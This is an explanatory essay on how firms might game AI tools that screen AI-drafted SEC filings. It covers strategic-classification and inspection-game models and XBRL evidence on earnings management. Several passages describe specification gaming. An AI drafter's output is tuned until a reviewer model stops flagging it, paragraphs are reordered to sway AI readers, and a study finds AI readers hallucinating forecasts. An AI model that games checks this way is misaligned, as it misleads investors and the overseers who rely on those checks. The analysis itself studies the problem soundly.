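# Gaming and legibility when AI systems audit AI-written company filings

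## How a company filing is written, checked and read

A company filing is a report that a company with publicly traded shares must submit to its regulator. In the United States the regulator is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the main filing is the annual report on Form 10-K. It describes the business and its risks, presents financial statements, and includes the executives' explanation of the year's results. Anyone can read it on the SEC's website, and investors use it to judge what the company is worth.

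Until recently, people did nearly all of the writing and most of the checking of company filings. Companies now have AI language models draft parts of their filings, and auditors, investors and the SEC use AI to go through them. A company that knows software will check its filings may start writing for the software, and the filings could then pass more checks without being any more truthful. People might also find them harder to follow, or stop trying to. How likely this is depends on who handles a filing before anyone relies on it, and what each of them does with it. The example here is Harrow, an invented company that makes industrial pumps, is publicly listed and is closing its books for the year.

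### From the ledger to the signature

Harrow's accounting staff record every transaction in a ledger, where each item is called a journal entry. Much of the year-end work is checking that records match. Staff check that each supplier's invoice agrees with the purchase order and delivery note (a three-way match), and that the ledger agrees with the bank's records. Clerks used to do this by hand or with simple rule-based programs. In KPMG's *Q&A with Kurt Hohl, SEC chief accountant*, Hohl said that some companies first tell him they are not really using AI, but when he probes, he finds that they use it for three-way matches and reconciliations. Fortune (2026) reported that finance staff at the technology company Hewlett Packard Enterprise rely on AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to pull, reconcile and analyse data for internal management use, but not for the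 filing itself.

Unlike matching, accruals often have no right answer. An accrual is income a company records before the cash arrives, or a cost it records before paying. Suppose Harrow ships $2 million of pumps in December and the customer pays in February. Harrow books the sale in December, when it earned the money, and records $2 million as owed by the customer. Accruals usually give a fairer picture of the year than the bank balance would, but they involve guesswork, because some customers will never pay. If customers owe Harrow $40 million in all and Harrow expects to lose 3 percent of it, that takes $1.2 million off profit, ignoring anything set aside in earlier years. If Harrow expects to lose 1 percent, it takes off only $0.4 million, so profit is $800,000 higher even though no money has moved. Executives who want to report a better year can skew estimates like this one.

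Companies also use AI for this work. The chipmaker ON Semiconductor uses it to find the information behind accrual entries, Maurer reported in *AI Is Co-Writing Financial Reports. Here's Why That Matters*, a Wall Street Journal article from late 2025. An analyst told Maurer that, at the time, a company might ask AI to calculate an entry, but its finance team then checked the suggestion, and AI generally did not post entries to the books. By November 2026, AI had moved into the estimates and judgments that external auditors review, according to O'Bannon's *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance*.

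The company then writes the prose, the most important part of which is Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A). There, executives give their own account of the results, of known trends that could affect the company, and of accounting estimates such as Harrow's 3 percent. Traditionally, a reporting manager writes the MD&A and circulates drafts for comment. ON Semiconductor's finance chief told Maurer that the company used to ask AI for one paragraph and was getting to the point of asking for a whole section, with less and less editing by its reporting manager. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's finance chief hoped that AI would one day write both the financial and non-financial parts of the company's SEC filings, with people continuing to vet them.

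Staff also label the numbers so that software can read them. The labels belong to a standard system called XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). If Harrow's revenue for 2026 was $412 million, the tagged figure looks roughly like this:

`<us-gaap:Revenues contextRef="FY2026" unitRef="USD" decimals="-6">412000000</us-gaap:Revenues>`

A program can work out from this that the number is revenue, which year it covers, what currency it is in, and that Harrow rounded it to the nearest million. If Harrow thinks no standard tag fits, it can create a custom one, such as `harrow:PumpRefurbishmentIncome`, but a program that compares companies then has nothing to compare it with. Staff used to pick tags by searching a long list of standard ones, but a language model can now suggest a tag from the wording of the line.

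Before Harrow files the report, its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that it is accurate and complete, as the SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy explains in *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*. Executives used to prepare by reading drafts and questioning their staff. An AI reviewer can now compare the draft with last year's report and list the contradictions before the executives open it. They must still sign the report themselves, even if nobody at the company wrote the text.

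### Two different checks

People use the word "audit" for two checks that have little in common.

The external auditor, an independent accounting firm, gives an opinion on whether the financial statements fairly present the company's position under US accounting rules. Auditors have traditionally tested a sample of journal entries, since no team could examine them all. AI tools can now go through every entry, according to a board member's remarks at the *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025) of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit listed companies. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has issued guidance on both auditors' own use of AI and its use by the companies they audit. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the guidance advises auditors to find out early how far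 a company relies on AI in its reporting.

The auditor's opinion covers only the financial statements. The MD&A counts as "other information" under the PCAOB's *AS 2710*. The auditor should read it and consider whether it is materially inconsistent with the financial statements, but has no obligation to corroborate it. If Harrow's revenue fell 12 percent but the MD&A gives the fall as 8 percent, the auditor should ask Harrow to correct the text. If Harrow refuses, the auditor should inform the audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) and consider stronger steps, up to withdrawing from the job. If the MD&A instead gives the right percentage and attributes the fall to "delayed orders", nothing in the statements contradicts that explanation, so the auditor need not find out whether it is true. But an auditor who knows that it is materially false should raise it with the company.

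This gap matters more when AI drafts the filing. According to Maurer, ON Semiconductor had gone furthest in using AI for sections with few numbers, and those are the sections where the external auditor does the least work.

The other check is the SEC's review. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), the Division of Corporation Finance reviews every company at least once every three years, and many more often. Staff may review the whole filing, only the financial statements and related sections such as the MD&A, or a single issue. If something looks deficient or unclear, they send comments, and the company explains itself or amends the filing. Many reviews end without comment. Staff give no opinion on the accounts, and the agency "does not vouch for the accuracy" of a 10-K. SEC staff could well ask Harrow which orders were delayed and why, which its auditor need not ask, but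 up to three years may pass before anyone at the SEC reads the sentence.

Software can also help SEC staff decide which filings to examine by ranking them automatically. Staff once had only their own reading and knowledge of an industry to guide them. The SEC set up an AI task force in August 2025, and Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026) lists support for risk assessments among the purposes of its tools. A September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", so readers searching for official documents may need that term (Hunter, *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities*, 2026). In this section, "audit" means the accounting firm's work, "screening" means software ranking filings for the SEC, and "review" means SEC staff reading them.

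### Legibility to software and to people

At the end of the chain are the investors. For decades they searched long filings for keywords. Now they can ask an AI tool whether a company has changed its accounting policies in the last few years and get an answer with citations, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026). Armand Capisciolto, who chairs Canada's Accounting Standards Board, has wondered whether anyone will go on reading financial statements from start to finish, and whether page counts will matter if nobody does. Disclosure Hub quotes his questions in *The impact of changes in technology, or: the ice is melting!*

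Legibility is how easily a reader can understand a text and check it. A passage is legible to software if a program can reliably find the information in it, extract it and compare it with other information. It is legible to people if a reader with ordinary financial knowledge can understand it and see how to test it. Usually the two go together. Clear headings help everyone. But consider this sentence from Harrow's MD&A:

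"Profit before tax of $3 million includes the gain described in Note 14, net of the costs described in Note 9."

A language model given the whole filing can look up both notes at once. Note 14 gives a $5 million gain on the sale of a warehouse, and Note 9 gives $1 million of costs for the sale. Without the net $4 million gain, Harrow lost $1 million. A person has to turn to two notes, perhaps sixty pages apart, and do the subtraction, and many won't. The sentence is accurate, and a program can check it in a second, but most human readers will think the pump business made money.

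Bradford Levy of the University of Chicago told Bloomberg Government that some AI models are less likely to look at material in the middle of a document, so position alone can affect what they pick up. He runs a class exercise in which students try to get a more favourable response from AI models to a company's report by moving paragraphs around, without rewriting anything. Other students then try to undo the effect. It is unclear how far real companies could do the same, because SEC rules fix the order of topics in a 10-K. Harrow could not move its MD&A to the front, though it could rearrange paragraphs within it. Bloomberg Government also reported that some companies already draft filings so that AI will miss or play down unwelcome information, but it named none, and the class exercise shows only that reordering can work.

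### Gaming, fraud and honest adaptation

It is acceptable to write for a reader, even if that reader is a machine. It becomes a problem when the writer meets the letter of a measured requirement but misses its purpose, which AI researchers call specification gaming.

Imagine an AI reviewer that flags any MD&A reporting a large change in revenue without a reason for it. Harrow's revenue fell 12 percent because its biggest customer went to a competitor. Harrow could write that next to the figure, so that the software connects the two. This is honest adaptation, and it helps human readers too. Harrow would be gaming the reviewer if it wrote instead that revenue fell "because of changes in customer demand". That explanation is true and has the form of a reason, so it clears the flag, but the reader learns almost nothing from it. If Harrow blamed a flood that never happened, it would be committing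 fraud.

The line between gaming and breaking the law is not always clear. US law also forbids companies to leave out material information if the omission makes a statement misleading, and the loss of a company's biggest customer may well be material. A checker can't tell from the text alone whether a vague sentence crosses that line. If Harrow's managers really don't know why sales fell, the vague sentence is the most they can honestly say. With an AI drafter, it's possible that no person chose to be vague. The model may have produced several versions, and the report used the only one the reviewer didn't flag.

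### The feedback chain

Each of these checks gives the company feedback. The auditor questions an estimate, SEC staff write a letter, or investors sell their shares, and Harrow's staff adjust the next draft. Companies have always worked this way, and it mostly helps, because they find out which passages were unclear. AI makes the feedback faster and cheaper. SEC staff comment on an annual report after the company has filed it, if they comment at all. An AI reviewer answers at once, so Harrow can run its draft through the same kind of model that investors use, change a paragraph and run it again, dozens of times in an afternoon.

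The faster the loop runs, the more it matters whether a company can learn the checking rule. The SEC keeps its selection criteria secret to protect the process, but it publishes its comment letters and the companies' replies no sooner than 20 business days after a review ends. Anyone with a language model can therefore study which passages drew questions and which answers satisfied the staff. There are good reasons to publish the letters, and I don't think doing so is a mistake.

 

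Investors' software is more exposed still, because companies can buy the same commercial models and practise on them.

Harrow's own AI reviewer, the auditor's tool and the investor's model all check the sentence about customer demand, but they only add protection if they make different mistakes. If all of them run on the same underlying model, or follow similar instructions, whatever gets past one will tend to get past the rest. Companies may not be able to tell whether their drafter and checker share a model, because they may not know which models they are using. *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* (Ho, 2026) reports that Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, asked in June 2026 whether management even has "the right handle" on the AI inside products it buys from outside providers.

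People are supposed to catch what the software misses, but they may stop looking. Maurer's article describes a shift from people "in the loop", who watch the AI's work closely, to people "on the loop", who step in only for exceptions. The second arrangement saves time because people review less, but it relies on the software to pick out the right exceptions, and the software will not flag a sentence tuned to pass its check. In a statement of 3 December 2026, Hohl said that companies may gradually verify fewer AI outputs one by one but must not give up human oversight, according to the Chinese-language report by 观点新媒体, *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026). Capisciolto raises a longer-term problem, asking where junior accountants will learn to judge whether AI's results are reasonable if AI does the work they used to learn on. Someone who has never had to estimate bad debts may not question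 Harrow's 1 percent.

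## What theory predicts when companies can learn the checking rule

Economists and computer scientists studied tests that people can game long before companies used AI to write filings. Their models are all simple, and most don't involve AI, but they show what the outcome depends on.

Suppose screening software scores each filing out of 100 and sends anything below 60 to SEC staff for review. Harrow's draft scores 50. A review would cost Harrow $15,000 in staff time and legal fees. Harrow could earn the missing 10 points by really improving the filing, which would cost $30,000 ($3,000 a point), or by changing only the wording and layout, which would cost $10,000 ($1,000 a point). If Harrow knows how the software scores filings, and nobody checks anything beyond the score, it will pay to change only the wording and layout.

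### Passing a known test

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this situation as a game between two players, "Jury" and "Contestant". In the paper's example, the number of books in a home predicts how well a child will do at school, but if a school admits children on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and changes his features if being accepted is worth more to him than the money or effort the change takes, which both players know. Jury wants to classify people by their original features.

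Jury's designers know what gaming costs, so they can allow for it in advance. Avoiding a review is worth $15,000, so at $1,000 a point a company will buy up to 15 cosmetic points. If the designers raise the pass mark from 60 to 75, only companies that would honestly have scored above 60 will find it worth reaching. Harrow would need 25 points, so it gives up. Honest companies bear part of the cost, since one that deserves a 65 would have passed before but must now buy 10 cosmetic points.

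This remedy works only if cosmetic changes are fairly expensive. If an AI drafter cuts the price of 10 cosmetic points from $10,000 to $2,000, then $15,000 buys 75 points. The pass mark would then have to be 135 out of 100, so no pass mark could separate good filings from bad ones.

A good rule is also harder to compute when Contestant's costs are complicated. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when costs are "separable", which roughly means that each state has a number attached and the cost of moving between two states is the difference between their numbers, as with books. For general costs, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a hardness result for the more modest goal of finding a locally optimal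 rule. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls separability "a strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement", and that seems right for filings. Separable costs imply that the same passing draft would be the least costly one for every company to produce, but a bank and a pump maker start from very different texts.

A checker may not need exact costs. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using costs that were only roughly right, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) considers a checker that doesn't know the costs and learns from how people respond over repeated rounds. This would be slow with annual reports, because the checker gets only one round a year while the price of AI drafting keeps changing.

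### Effort goes where the measurement is

A good filing has several qualities, some much easier to measure than others, and a single score hides these differences. For example, software can check whether every percentage in the MD&A agrees with the financial statements more easily than it can tell whether the executives were candid about why sales fell.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when someone has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Their leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers would work harder on the basic skills in the test, but might do so by neglecting curiosity and clear writing. In the model, an agent divides effort between tasks, the employer sees noisy measurements, and pay rises in a straight line with what the employer measures. For one measurable task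 and one that nobody can measure, the best reward per unit of measured performance is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder one task gets as the agent does more of the other. The denominator reduces the reward when the measurement is noisy (σ²) and the agent dislikes risk (r). But even with perfect measurement, the best reward can be less than B₁. Suppose that consistent numbers are worth 10, candour is worth 8, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is ½. The best reward is then 10 − 8 × ½ = 6, because a stronger reward would pull too much effort away from candour.

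In some cases the best reward for measurable performance is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose punctuality the customer can measure but whose attention to detail the customer can't. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and time spent on one task is time taken from the other, the customer should pay a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time. The proof assumes that the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. That is plausible for many people who write filings, because they have professional standards and would rather not mislead anyone.

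For filings, the model implies that a high score from an AI reviewer should not bring a company too large a benefit. Harrow's staff have some reason to polish what the software measures if a good score only moves the company down the queue for review. They have a much stronger reason if it exempts Harrow from review, and they'll then put less effort into the candid paragraph about the lost customer. AI drafting could ease the conflict if it takes over the routine consistency work and leaves people more time for the explanations. But it could equally make the score so easy to polish that nobody gets round to the explanations.

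### Checking at random

Suppose now that someone looks past the score and closely examines some of the filings that pass. Suppose also that this deep check always exposes cosmetic change, and that the company then pays a penalty of $50,000. If the probability of a deep check is p, gaming costs Harrow an average of 10 + 50p, in thousands of dollars, and accepting the review costs 15. Gaming is cheaper when 10 + 50p < 15, so a p above 10 percent deters it.

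If AI drafting cuts the cosmetic cost from $10,000 to $2,000, gaming is profitable while 2 + 50p < 15, in thousands of dollars. To deter it, the checker must deep-check more than 26 percent of filings, up from 10 percent. It could keep checking 10 percent if the penalty rose from $50,000 to more than $130,000. These figures assume that a deep check never misses. If it catches only half of the gamed filings, the checker must deep-check more than 52 percent.

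Deterrence doesn't improve Harrow's filing either. Harrow stops gaming, but real improvement still costs $30,000, twice as much as the review, so it accepts the review. That may be good enough, since SEC staff then read the filing, but it adds to their workload.

The example treats p as fixed, but the checker chooses it, and checking costs money. Inspection games model this choice. They began with arms control in the 1960s, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) lists auditing and accounting among the later applications. In the simplest version (*Inspection and crime prevention*, 2013), the inspector and the other player each choose without seeing the other's choice, and no fixed plan is stable. If the inspector always checks, nobody cheats and the checks waste money. If the inspector therefore stops checking, cheating becomes worthwhile again. The only equilibrium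 is for both to choose at random, so some cheating always remains.

The amount of gaming that remains depends on what a check costs the checker and what catching a gamed filing is worth to it. Say that a deep check costs $4,000 and a catch is worth $40,000. Checking is worthwhile only if more than one filing in ten is gamed, so the gaming rate settles at 10 percent. Surprisingly, neither the $50,000 penalty nor the cost of cosmetic change affects that rate. Cheaper AI drafting raises the rate of checking from 10 to 26 percent but leaves the rate of gaming unchanged, and with a bigger penalty, the checker can check less often. George Tsebelis made this argument about crime in 1989, according to *Policy Making for a Mixed Strategy Game between Taxpayers and Tax Authorities*, which also describes later work by Kim and Kim. They found that behaviour in such a game can oscillate, so the equilibrium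 may be a poor guide to policy. It is also a poor guide if the checker has a fixed budget. A regulator with only enough staff to check 10 percent of filings can't increase that to 26 percent when drafting gets cheaper, so gaming rises.

The checker does better by committing in advance. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) studies an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over time. If the inspector publicly commits to a random schedule, the other player obeys the law as long as inspections remain, even though the odds of inspection are the same as without the commitment. In Harrow's case, the checker would promise to examine, say, 27 percent of passing filings, even in years when it finds nothing. Companies have to believe that promise, and a checker that keeps finding nothing will be under pressure to spend the money elsewhere.

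### When real improvement is the cheapest way to pass

Some of the changes that companies make are ones the checker wants, but Hardt and colleagues count every change as gaming. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked when a rule can steer people towards the changes the checker wants.

In their example, a student has a test and some homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If only one of the two counted, the student would gain more by cheating or copying than by studying. But if the teacher counts both equally, an hour of studying earns 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying earns 3, so the student studies.

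Some weighting of the two marks can make studying the best choice as long as no mix of cheating and copying achieves the same result in less time. To match one hour of study, a student would need 2/3 of an hour of cheating plus 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 1⅓ hours in total, so such a weighting exists. If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, the student could match an hour of study in 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8 of an hour, and no weighting would work. A more complex rule wouldn't work either, because Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if any reasonable rule can bring about the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can.

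Something similar could work for filings. One check might test whether the MD&A gives a reason for the fall in revenue, and a second whether that reason fits the figures for Harrow's largest customers. "Changes in customer demand" would pass only the first check, but naming the lost customer would pass both. In the earlier example, if each real improvement earned points on three checks, Harrow could get its 10 points for $10,000 instead of $30,000. Even if cosmetic change cost $2,000, deep checks on a little over 16 percent of filings would then be enough, and Harrow would improve the filing because that would now cost less than the review.

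AI drafting could undo this too, because it raises the points gained from an hour of gaming, much like the move from 3 points to 5. If companies must game each check separately, adding a third check makes gaming slower than honest work again, since matching an hour of honest work then takes 3 × 2/5, or 1.2, hours. But a language model can rewrite a paragraph to satisfy every check on the wording at once. If an hour of such rewriting adds 5 points to every check, matching an hour of honest work takes only 0.4 hours, however many checks there are. More checks help only if they rest on something that rewriting can't change, such as whether the customers later paid.

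Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that the checker knows how effort turns into points, and that people spend a fixed amount of effort and always want a higher score. A company, however, may only want to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models people who make only enough effort to be reasonably confident of passing, and who may not know the rule because it is complex or proprietary.

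### Secret rules and published rules

The obvious way to limit gaming is to keep the rule secret. If Harrow doesn't know what earns a point, it can't aim to raise its score by exactly 10. Secrecy also makes gaming more work, because a company has to polish its whole filing without knowing which parts affect the score.

Hardt and colleagues write that secrecy "is not a robust solution", since rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions, though they accept that it may sometimes be necessary. How fast a company can work out a rule depends on how often it can try. Suppose Harrow knows its own score but not the pass mark, which could be anywhere from 1 to 100. It submits a draft that scores 50. If that passes, it tries 25, and if not, 75, halving the range each time. Seven tries are enough to find the mark. With one filing a year, that takes seven years, and the regulator will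 probably have changed the mark by then. With unlimited access to the same software, it takes a few minutes. Real rules have many more parts and take longer to find, but unlimited access is still much faster than one filing a year.

Keeping the checking rule secret also hurts honest companies, because a reporting manager who wants to explain a fall in revenue properly gets no guidance on what a good explanation looks like. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. In practice, these may be companies that can afford advisers who used to work for the regulator.

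The models suggest that a regulator can publish parts of its checking rule and keep the rest secret. It can publish the standard, for instance that an explanation should name the cause and give its size, because a company that writes to that standard has done what the regulator wanted. It can also publish the odds of a deep check, since Von Stengel's result depends on companies knowing them. It should not reveal the shortcuts the software uses to estimate whether a filing meets the standard, or which filings the random draw has picked. Companies can't learn anything about a fair draw through repeated queries, so it makes sense to have people check some filings at random, regardless of how the software rates them.

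### When AI readers make things up

Companies can also adapt to a known weakness in the reader. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues studied one such weakness, hallucination, in *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, which was on the programme of the American Finance Association's *Corporate Disclosure* session (2026). Hallucination is the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods.

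The model is about information that a company may publish or keep to itself, such as a profit forecast. Investors normally assume that a silent company has something to hide, so companies with fairly good news publish it. This makes the remaining silent companies look worse, which pushes more of them to publish, until nearly all do. In the model, a company can't lie, and it doesn't know whether a person or an AI will read its filing. A person sometimes misses a published forecast. The AI never misses one, but if there is no forecast it invents a figure, and investors can't tell an invented figure from a real one.

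An invented figure may look like a decent forecast, so investors can mistake a silent company for one that had good news. Investors know this and trust real forecasts less, which also makes publishing less rewarding. Suppose that companies' news is spread evenly from −100 to +100 and that human readers miss nothing. Every company publishes if people do all the reading, but only those with news above zero publish if AI does all of it. If the two are equally likely, the paper's formula puts the cut-off at about −41, so 29 percent of companies stay silent. In that case, when the AI reports a forecast of +50, an investor values the company's news at only about +15.

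Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues tested the premise by prompting GPT-3.5 Turbo 10,000 times for companies' 2020 earnings forecasts. It produced a forecast in 61.5 percent of cases where the company had issued none, and failed to give one in 23.3 percent of cases where the company had issued one. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model and was relying on its training data, whereas many investors now use tools that search the filing and cite it.

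The main test followed 1,252 US companies from 2021 to 2023 and compared those covered by at least one analyst with a technical background with the rest. After the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the first group became less likely to issue forecasts. The drop was 19.8 percent of the average rate for forecasts of any kind and 37 percent for earnings forecasts. The two groups had followed similar trends before the launch. Analysts also reacted less to the forecasts the first group still issued, as the model predicts.

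The study's main weakness is that it did not observe who was using AI. It relies instead on a survey in which 46 percent of workers with science and engineering degrees used generative AI at work, against 40 percent of those with business, economics or communication degrees. That is a small difference to explain such a large effect. Companies with technical analysts may also differ in other ways. For instance, AI may have changed their business prospects more. One supporting test also gave mixed results: the drop was larger for companies with foreign operations, as the theory suggests, but the difference was much less clear for those with more geographic segments.

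The prediction can reverse, with companies publishing more, if the AI usually detects that a company has published no forecast. Silence then counts against the company more than it would with a human reader, who might simply have missed the forecast. Companies also publish more if invented figures are easy to spot. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under noisy information processing*, reach a similar conclusion for noisy intermediaries in general, including auditors, and warn against assuming that more friction means less disclosure. The 2022 result may therefore already be out of date for better models. It also has little bearing on the required parts of a 10-K, where staying silent may be illegal.

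### What the models leave out

Most of this analysis leaves out reputation. Harrow files every year and will want to borrow money for decades, so being caught gaming costs it more than the penalty itself. If lost trust adds $50,000 to the cost of exposure, the deep-check rate that deters gaming falls from 10 to 5 percent, or from 26 to 13 percent with cheap AI drafting.

The risk of shareholder lawsuits also deters some gaming, though the example leaves deterrence to the checker. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao and colleagues (2023) found that companies with more machine readers avoid words that the software counts as negative, and that they do so more when their risk of being sued is lower.

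In these models, the checker wants to find the truth and lacks only information or money, but an external auditor also wants to keep the client who pays its fees. *Game Theory And The Auditor's Penalty Regime* (Hatherly, Nadeau and Thomas, 1996) models the audit as a cooperative game, in which the auditor and the company agree on a joint strategy in response to the regulator's penalties. If this model is more accurate, the regulator has to set penalties with both the auditor and the company in mind.

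All the models also assume that somebody decides to game the checking rule. The threat of a deep check deters only people who know there is something to find, so it does little if an AI drafter produced the vague sentence and nobody at Harrow chose it.

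## What XBRL adoption did to earnings management

Between 2009 and 2011, the SEC made US-listed companies tag their financial statements in XBRL. Software could then compare a company's numbers with its competitors' with far less work, so the change is a real-world test of how companies respond when machines can check them. Researchers have mostly looked at earnings management, the use of accounting choices or business decisions to make reported profit look the way managers want. Harrow would be doing this if it cut its bad-debt estimate from 3 percent to 1 percent just to raise its reported profit.

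### Three starting dates

The SEC's *Interactive Data to Improve Financial Reporting* (2009) phased in the XBRL requirement by company size. Companies with more than $5 billion of publicly held shares started with reports for periods ending on or after 15 June 2009. Other large companies, those above $700 million according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information Processing Costs and Corporate Tax Aggressiveness* (2016), followed a year later, and everyone else a year after that. In its first year, a company tagged each footnote to its accounts as a single block of text. After that, it had to tag every number in the footnotes separately.

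The rule did not cover the MD&A, and it did not require executives to certify the tagged version as they certify the report. At first, the tags were in a separate file that people could read only with special software. The SEC's *Inline XBRL Filing of Tagged Data* (2018) moved the tags into the readable report. Stock prices then reflected companies' financial information faster, according to the American Accounting Association's *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the iXBRL Adoption*.

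The staggered start lets researchers compare companies that had started tagging with companies that had not. Suppose a measure of earnings management at the largest companies averaged 5 percent of assets before they started tagging and 4 percent afterwards. Tagging may have caused the fall, but so may anything else that happened in 2009. Suppose also that the measure fell from 6 to 5.4 percent over the same period at companies that were not tagging yet. Something other than tagging must have caused that 0.6-point fall. If it affected the largest companies equally, tagging accounts for the remaining 0.4 points of their 1-point fall.

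This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without tagging, though they can start at different levels. Nobody can observe that directly, but the second stage provides a partial check. A real effect of tagging should appear again a year later, when the next group starts, whereas the effect of a single event in 2009 should not.

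The comparison gets weaker as more companies adopt XBRL. Once the smallest companies started in 2011, almost no untagged US companies were left for comparison. The method is therefore best at measuring the short-term effect on large companies, and less useful for measuring effects on companies of Harrow's size or effects five years later.

### Measuring managed profit

Researchers can't see why Harrow chose 1 percent. Instead, they estimate what accruals a company like Harrow would normally have and treat the rest as "discretionary". The usual tool is the modified Jones model, which Szívós and Poszavecz (2026), in *From Accruals to Real Activities*, set out in a form close to this:

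TA/A = β₁ × (1/A) + β₂ × (ΔSales − ΔReceivables)/A + β₃ × PPE/A + ε

TA is total accruals, or profit minus the cash that the business brought in. A is total assets at the start of the year, and dividing by it makes large and small companies comparable. ΔSales is the change in sales, which the model includes because a growing company normally has more unpaid invoices and stock. The model subtracts ΔReceivables, the change in what customers owe, because a company can inflate its sales by booking credit sales too early. PPE is property, plant and equipment, which lose value each year and so reduce profit without using cash. Researchers estimate the three β coefficients from data on many companies. The part of accruals that the model doesn't predict, ε, is the company's discretionary accruals. Some versions, including the one Szívós and Poszavecz used, add the previous year's return on assets,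 since very profitable companies tend to have different accruals from struggling ones.

Suppose that Harrow started the year with assets of $400 million and has equipment and buildings that cost $200 million. Its sales fell by $56 million, and the amount its customers owe fell by $6 million. If the coefficients are 2, 0.08 and −0.06, with amounts in millions, Harrow's normal accruals are:

2 × (1/400) + 0.08 × (−50/400) − 0.06 × (200/400) = −0.035

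That is −3.5 percent of assets, or −$14 million. Harrow reported a profit of $3 million, ignoring tax, and took in $13 million of cash from operations, so its total accruals were −$10 million. The $4 million difference counts as discretionary, so it looks as if Harrow's managers pushed up profit by that amount.

Harrow may not have manipulated its earnings. It made a net gain of $4 million on its warehouse, which raised its profit but not its operating cash flow. The gain was real and disclosed, and it explains the whole discrepancy. Cutting the bad-debt estimate from 3 to 1 percent, which would be manipulation, would add only $0.8 million to profit, or 0.2 percent of assets. Discretionary accruals are therefore a poor guide to any one company. They are more useful when averaged over many companies, as long as the errors don't change at the same time as the thing being studied.

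### The fall in accruals

*Does XBRL Adoption Constrain Earnings Management?* (Kim, Kim and Lim, 2019) provides the main US evidence. It compares quarters when companies had to file in XBRL with quarters before the requirement applied to them, and uses the requirement's three stages for a difference-in-differences analysis. It measures earnings management by the absolute value of discretionary accruals, which treats $4 million too much the same as $4 million too little. This makes sense because managers sometimes understate profit in a good year so they can report it in a bad one.

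Absolute discretionary accruals fell significantly after companies started tagging their filings in XBRL. The fall was associated with the use of standard tags, but not significantly with the use of custom tags. This is consistent with comparison deterring manipulation, since custom tags make filings harder to compare.

However, the first stage began just as the US economy was coming out of the financial crisis. Many companies' sales had collapsed and they had written down their assets, so their accruals were unusual whether or not anyone was manipulating them. As business recovered, measured discretionary accruals could have shrunk even without tagging. The staged comparison removes this problem only if large and small companies recovered in much the same way, which is doubtful because large companies can usually borrow more easily.

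Quarterly data add to the difficulty. Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh (2017), in *The Effects of Firm Growth and Model Specification Choices*, showed that the usual models don't properly account for the accruals that growth naturally produces in a quarter. Because the relationship between growth and accruals isn't linear, the models can misclassify very fast growth or a steep decline as manipulation. This is a particular concern in a period when growth rates changed so much. But it doesn't explain why standard tags mattered and custom tags didn't, unless companies that used many custom tags also recovered differently.

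It is also unclear how much tagging changed for the largest companies, because big investors could already buy databases of company figures. But *Revisiting accounting based return anomalies* reports that the figures in such databases often differ from the filings, sometimes by enough to affect decisions. Tagging gave software the numbers as companies had filed them. It probably reduced this kind of earnings management, at least for a time, but the fall in measured accruals may overstate the effect.

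### Custom tags and tagging errors

Before the rule took effect, some people warned the SEC that custom tags could become so common that companies would be hard to compare. The SEC replied that it would add widely used custom tags to the standard list each year. The warning seems to have been right in the early years. In *Effects of the SEC's XBRL mandate on financial reporting comparability* (2015), Dhole and colleagues found that financial statements became less comparable in the first years of mandatory tagging, and they blamed custom tags (cited in Hsieh, Wang and Abdolmohammadi, *Does XBRL disclosure management solution influence earnings release efficiency and earnings management?*, 2019).

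A company could use custom tags to hide information. If Harrow reports its repair income under `harrow:PumpRefurbishmentIncome`, nobody may notice that it earns twice as much per repair as its competitors. But Harrow may also need the tag. Rao and colleagues, cited in Hsieh and colleagues' review, found more custom tags at larger companies, at companies where the chief executive also chairs the board, and at companies with more independent directors. A powerful chief executive might have something to hide, but independent directors should make hiding harder, and large companies have more unusual items to report, so the pattern doesn't suggest that concealment was the main motive.

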